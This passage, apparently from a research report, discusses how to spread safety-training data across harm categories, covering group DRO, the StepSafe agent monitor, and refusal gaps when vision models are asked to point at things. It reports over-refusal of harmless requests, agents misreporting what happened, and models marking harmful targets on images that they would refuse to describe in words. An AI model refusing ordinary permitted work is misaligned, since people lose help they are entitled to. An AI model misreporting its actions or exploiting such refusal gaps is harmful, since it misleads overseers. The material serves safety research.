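The gap was widest at 150 examples, and even there the two margins of error just touched. Adding more examples helped far more than balancing them, perhaps because a large random sample includes enough of the rarer harms anyway. The scores are averages, so they can't show whether the rarest categories gained the most.

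### More examples where the model fails

A developer can divide new training examples in proportion to current failure rates, whereas balancing treats a category the model already handles well the same as one where it often fails. Assistant B, from the imaginary profiles at the start, failed on 2% of requests about fraud, 3% about harassment, 5% about privacy and 30% about cheating. Out of 400 new examples, fraud would get 20, harassment 30, privacy 50 and cheating 300.

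This rule allocates no examples to a category with no measured failures, so the model could get worse there unnoticed. Dividing half the examples equally and half by failure rate would give the four categories 60, 65, 75 and 200 examples. Before training against a high failure rate, the developer should also check that it doesn't reflect a deliberate policy or a judge's mistake. After each round of training, the developer should measure the rates again with fresh prompts.

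### Minimising the worst category's loss

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, replaces the average with the worst category. If *θ* stands for the model's parameters and *L*ᵢ(*θ*) for its average loss in category *i*, the aim is

minimise over *θ* the largest of *L*₁(*θ*), *L*₂(*θ*), …, *L*ₖ(*θ*)

The worst category can change from one moment to the next, so the usual algorithm keeps a weight *q*ᵢ for every category and shifts the weights gradually. At each step it measures the losses, updates the weights, and trains the model on the weighted sum of the losses. The update is

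*q*ᵢ ← *q*ᵢ exp(*η* *L*ᵢ) / Σⱼ *q*ⱼ exp(*η* *L*ⱼ)

where *η* sets how fast the weights move, and the division makes them add up to 1. With *η* = 1, and losses that stay the same for two steps, the weights change like this:

| Category | Loss | Starting weight | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.1 | 25% | 17% | 10% |
| Harassment | 0.2 | 25% | 19% | 13% |
| Privacy | 0.3 | 25% | 21% | 15% |
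| Cheating | 1.0 | 25% | 43% | 62% |

In real training, the extra weight on cheating should bring its loss down, and its weight then stops growing once another category is worse.

Suppose the loss for cheating can't fall below 0.8 because many legitimate homework questions look the same as requests to cheat. The loss for fraud could then rise from 0.1 to 0.8 without making this objective worse. A developer would probably want to give some weight to the average loss too, or leave out categories where ambiguity keeps the loss high.

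Large models raise another difficulty for group DRO, described in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2019). A large network can fit its training data perfectly, so the loss is close to zero in every group and there is no worst group to correct. The weak group shows up only on new data. Stopping training early or penalising large parameters more strongly raised accuracy in the worst group by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks. For safety training, this suggests setting each group's weight by the model's loss on prompts it hasn't trained on.

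In *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2025) applied group DRO to safety training, but they split the safety examples by whether a model "forgot" them at least once, rather than by kind of harm. To find the forgotten examples, they fine-tuned a safe model on ordinary data mixed with 10% harmful examples and recorded where its answers changed from safe to harmful. The forgotten examples overlapped heavily across fine-tuning tasks and were often of kinds that were rare in the safety data.

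Training that favoured whichever group was doing worse made models less harmful after later fine-tuning on four tasks. The grouping needs no taxonomy, so in principle it could pick out a neglected harm that nobody had named, but only if that harm is already in the safety data.

Other methods focus on the worst answers rather than the worst category. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) points out that Safe RLHF, a standard method, limits only the average harm of a model's answers and guarantees nothing about the worst ones. One alternative is to minimise conditional value at risk, which is the average loss over, say, the worst 5% of cases. If those cases are mostly about cheating, training will focus on cheating even if no one has labelled them as such.

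*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) used this measure and a related one in preference training, and broke the results down by type of harm. On the most severe prompts, the two versions that focused on bad outcomes were the most robust in all six categories the paper singles out: mental manipulation, physical harm, privacy, human trafficking, sexual content and violence. That is encouraging, but all six are serious and familiar harms.

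The choice of training method can also affect one category of harm without changing another. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) compared its method with Safe RLHF on 20 jailbreak prompts in each of ten categories, with people judging the answers. On physical harm, Safe RLHF failed on 8 of the 20 prompts and the newer method failed on 1. On economic harm, each method failed on 2. Two failures in 20 are compatible with a true rate from 3% to 30%, so the test could easily have missed a real difference on economic harm.

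### Filling gaps in the training data: StepSafe

In *StepSafe*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) used both missing coverage and current failures to decide what to add. StepSafe monitors an AI agent and, before each action, decides whether to let the agent continue, ask for clarification or stop it.

The researchers labelled every violation in four ways: the rule the agent broke (12 categories), the mistake it made (10), the harm that resulted (10) and where the pressure to misbehave came from (8). Each round of red-teaming then worked as follows:

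1. Run the current monitor on the training data and group its errors by category.
2. List the categories with too few confirmed violations.
3. Have a language model write new scenarios aimed at both.
4. Give each unsafe scenario a harmless twin, identical up to the violation and then different in one respect, such as a permission or a recipient.
5. Have a model review each pair and discard those that don't hold together.

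For example, an agent might be about to email customer records to an outside firm. In the harmless version, company policy authorises that firm to receive them. A monitor that reacts only to the words "customer records" will judge both cases the same way and get one wrong.

The process added 512 unsafe scenarios, each with its twin. The monitor's errors supplied the targets for 328 and the gaps in coverage for the other 184. This changed the make-up of the unsafe training data considerably:

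| Category | Growth in its share of unsafe examples |
|---|---|
| Misreporting or omitting what happened | 7.9 times |
| Losing track of the current state of a task | 3.6 times |
| Unsafe recovery or reporting after an incident | 3.2 times |
| Pressure from the agent's stored memory | 2.7 times |
| Misleading claims about identity, facts or status | 2.1 times |
| Unfair treatment of a person or group | 2.0 times |
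| Pressure from another agent | 1.6 times |

These multiples describe growth in a category's share, so a category that grew eightfold from 0.5% would still make up only 4%. Environmental harm and violations that stem from a faulty policy stayed essentially uncovered, even though both were on the researchers' list and the procedure was supposed to look for categories with few examples. The scenarios came from 12 domains such as finance, healthcare and public services. None of these is an obvious source of ecological damage, which may be why the environmental gap remained.

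Adding the scenarios to training improved every overall measure. The monitor let fewer harms through and interrupted fewer safe tasks. The complete version, built on a model with 4 billion parameters, failed to step in on time in 27.6% of unsafe cases, compared with 33.3% for the untrained model. It left 80.0% of safe cases uninterrupted, compared with 64.1%. Most of the improvement over the untrained model may come from other parts of the method.

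Gu and colleagues kept the red-teamed scenarios out of the tests, so the gain isn't just memorisation. But the results combine all violations, so they don't show whether the monitor improved most at catching misreporting, the category that grew most. One model, GPT-5.6, also wrote, rendered and reviewed the scenarios, so it could miss the same harm at all three stages.

A side experiment shows how much balance can matter when the data are very lopsided. About 85% of the recorded steps needed no intervention. When the researchers fine-tuned the monitor on all the steps, it missed 67.1% of unsafe cases and interrupted 13.7% of safe tasks. With a better balance between safe and unsafe steps, it missed 38.7% of unsafe cases but interrupted 20.8% of safe tasks.

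### Requests to point at something

Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, found that models refused harmful requests less often when asked to mark a point or box on an image, known as visual grounding, than when asked to answer in words. One model refused to say which part of a room someone could use to inject drugs without staff noticing, but drew a box when asked to mark the spot. Across five models and three kinds of harm, refusal rates were 31 to 59 percentage points lower on average for visual grounding.

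The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on 120 refusals, 1,400 harmless requests close to the harmful ones, and 1,548 ordinary pointing tasks. Its refusals of harmful requests to point rose in almost every category:

| Kind of harm | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Direct harm, 15 categories | 0% to 33% | 94% to 100% |
| Social bias, 9 categories | 10% to 31% | 87% to 98% |
| Physical harm to a person | 2.8% | 97.2% |
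| Physical harm to a robot | 5.1% | 59.0% |
| Physical harm to property | 6.0% | 64.0% |

The last three rows come from a robot-safety benchmark that was absent from the training data. It has only 164 requests, but the gap between people and the other two targets is much too large to be due to chance.

Training attention doesn't fully explain this weakness, since harm to people in that benchmark was just as absent from training. A better clue is that, before fine-tuning, the model already refused 91.7% of written requests about harming a person but only 28.2% for robots and 40.0% for property. The training seems to have carried this uneven judgement over to pointing. Harm to property is also less serious, and a developer might reasonably tolerate more of it.

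A second version, trained on 300 refusals in a format that kept the box but put it in a corner where it was useless, refused 87.2% of the robot requests and 86.0% of the property requests. Either the 300 refusals or the format could be responsible for this result.

Shayegani and colleagues also left out whole kinds of harm, which makes this one of the more direct tests of transfer:

| Refusals in the training data | Direct harm | Social bias | Robot safety |
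|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.7% | 15.0% | 4.9% |
| Direct harm only | 93.5% | 73.4% | 82.9% |
| Social bias only | 78.5% | 90.7% | 25.6% |
| Both | 96.5% | 92.8% | 68.9% |

The rough method used earlier for political persuasion gives transfer of about 0.44 from direct harm to social bias and 0.65 in the other direction, but only 0.11 from social bias to robot safety. Blanket caution can't explain much of this, because the model refused at most 4% of harmless pointing requests about direct harm and bias. Some of the transfer probably comes from learning that a model may refuse to point at something, which is a lesson common to all the categories.

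Refusals on robot safety fell from 82.9% to 68.9% after the bias data was added. The drop might be chance variation between training runs, but a developer who tested only the two trained categories would have missed it.

The form of the answer mattered as much as the subject. When the safety data contained only written answers, the model refused no more than 3% of harmful pointing requests, fewer than before training. Those data included only 20 refusals, but that was enough to raise written refusals of direct harm from 78.0% to 86.5%. A developer could therefore cover every category in a taxonomy and still leave gaps in all of them when a request calls for another form of answer.

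### Training on reasons and written policies

Even a well-balanced list of attacks includes only harms that somebody has thought of. The alternative is to teach the model why some requests are harmful, for example by training it on reasoning that applies a written policy, as OpenAI does. Supporters expect that a model that has learned not to help users deceive third parties will apply that principle to fake reviews, bought essays and deceptions that no red team has tried. The best result for this approach comes from *Teaching Claude Why*, where training on a small set of thoughtful advice nearly eliminated misbehaviour in very different situations.

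Training on reasons also seems to make refusals more precise. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared models trained on statements of refusal, on the reasons for refusing, and on both. The models trained on reasons alone refused the fewest harmless requests, with either 256 or 2,048 safety examples. This doesn't show that they handled unlisted harms any better.

*Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) examined 23 models and found that many failed to separate opposed moral categories in their internal activity. It used 251,334 human moral judgements to train models in two ways. Ordinary training on the answers taught models to state the intended judgements, but it hardly changed their internal categories and made them easier to jailbreak. Training the internal categories themselves improved the stated judgements less but made the models more resistant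 across several benchmarks and kinds of attack.

Models don't always apply the principles they are given, judging by ChatGPT's uneven refusals under a single rule on roleplay with teenagers and by Lindsey's assessment of Claude's character training. Written policies can also have gaps, especially if a developer writes a separate one for each category of harm. Principles therefore seem useful as a supplement to broad testing but not as a replacement for it, because only testing reveals where a model fails to apply them.

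### Over-refusal by category

Every method above can make a model refuse too much, and this also varies by subject. After Shayegani and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B, it refused 24.7% of the harmless requests in MOSSBench, a set of image questions that look risky, up from 15.3%. The rate stayed at 20% for requests that exaggerate a risk, but rose from 17% to 28% for requests that mention a harm in order to oppose it, and from 9% to 26% for requests whose only harmful reading is far-fetched.

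*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation relevant to heavily trained categories. The researchers removed only the harmful part of harmful training requests, so that a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening it legally. A Llama 3 model refused 4% of these harmless versions before safety training and 71% after. When the researchers reworded the harmless versions to be less and less like the originals, refusals fell to 45%.

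If models refuse harmless requests because they resemble harmful training examples, a category with thousands of harmful examples should show more over-refusal than one with a handful. This is an inference, because the experiment measured resemblance, not the number of examples per category. The visual-grounding results complicate it. Over-refusal stayed below 4% on the two kinds of harm that the model had trained on most directly, but rose on an unrelated benchmark. The training data included harmless counterparts for those two kinds of harm. When the researchers removed all the harmless counterparts, the model refused every harmless pointing request about bias.

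How closely the harmless examples match the refused requests seems to matter. Xue and colleagues compared about 22,000 general harmless examples with 248 made from the harmful requests themselves. The Llama model refused 96% of ordinary school maths problems after training with the general set, but only 1% with the matched set. With the matched set, however, the share of harmful requests it fulfilled on SORRY-Bench rose from 1.4% to 8.0%, and it still refused 59% of a set of especially confusing harmless prompts.

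A developer should therefore spread harmless examples across categories as deliberately as it spreads attacks. López-Ávila and colleagues did so with 18 types of harmless prompt, including satire, historical discussion and professional contexts.

Data preparation can undo some of this work by removing the prompts a model refuses most often. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model answered harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks, four times each, and refused 17.5% of the time. The researchers kept a prompt for training only if at least one of its four answers wasn't a refusal, which excluded 9% of the prompts. If refusals were spread randomly, only about one prompt in a thousand would have been refused all four times. The excluded 9% accounted for around half of all refusals.

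The reward can also help. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) scores answers for safety, usefulness and honesty, and prioritizes safety only on harmful prompts. On harmless prompts, the reward is the lowest of the three scores, so high safety can't make up for low usefulness. A needless refusal might score 1 for safety, 0.1 for usefulness and 1 for honesty, so its reward would be 0.1 instead of the average, 0.7.

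### Reporting both rates

For each category, a developer should publish the failure rate on harmful requests beside the refusal rate on harmless requests about the same subject, with the number of prompts behind each. Gu and colleagues combine the two kinds of error in a single figure, Youden's index:

*J* = 1 − failure rate − over-refusal rate

*J* is the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the refusal rate on harmless ones, so it is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that refuses everything. In the visual-grounding study, the version trained without harmless examples refused 99.8% of harmful pointing requests about bias and 100% of harmless ones, so its *J* is about zero. The full version refused 92.8% of the harmful requests and 1.3% of the harmless ones, so its *J* is 0.915.

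The index shouldn't replace the two rates, because a model that fails on 20% of harmful requests and never over-refuses has the same *J* as one that refuses 20% of harmless requests and never fails on harmful ones. Matched pairs are a stricter check because the model has to judge both the safe and the unsafe task correctly. On 327 such pairs, the untrained version of StepSafe's monitor judged both tasks correctly 36.4% of the time and flagged both 55.0% of the time. After training, it judged both correctly 75.5% of the time and flagged both 16.5% of the time.

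The right balance between the failure rate and the over-refusal rate depends on how people use the model. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 requests about medicines are harmful. Cutting the failure rate from 20% to 10% prevents one harmful answer. If the same training raises over-refusal from 2% to 7%, the model also refuses about 50 more ordinary requests. That could be worth it if the one harmful answer might kill somebody, but it would be hard to justify if the harm were a fake restaurant review.
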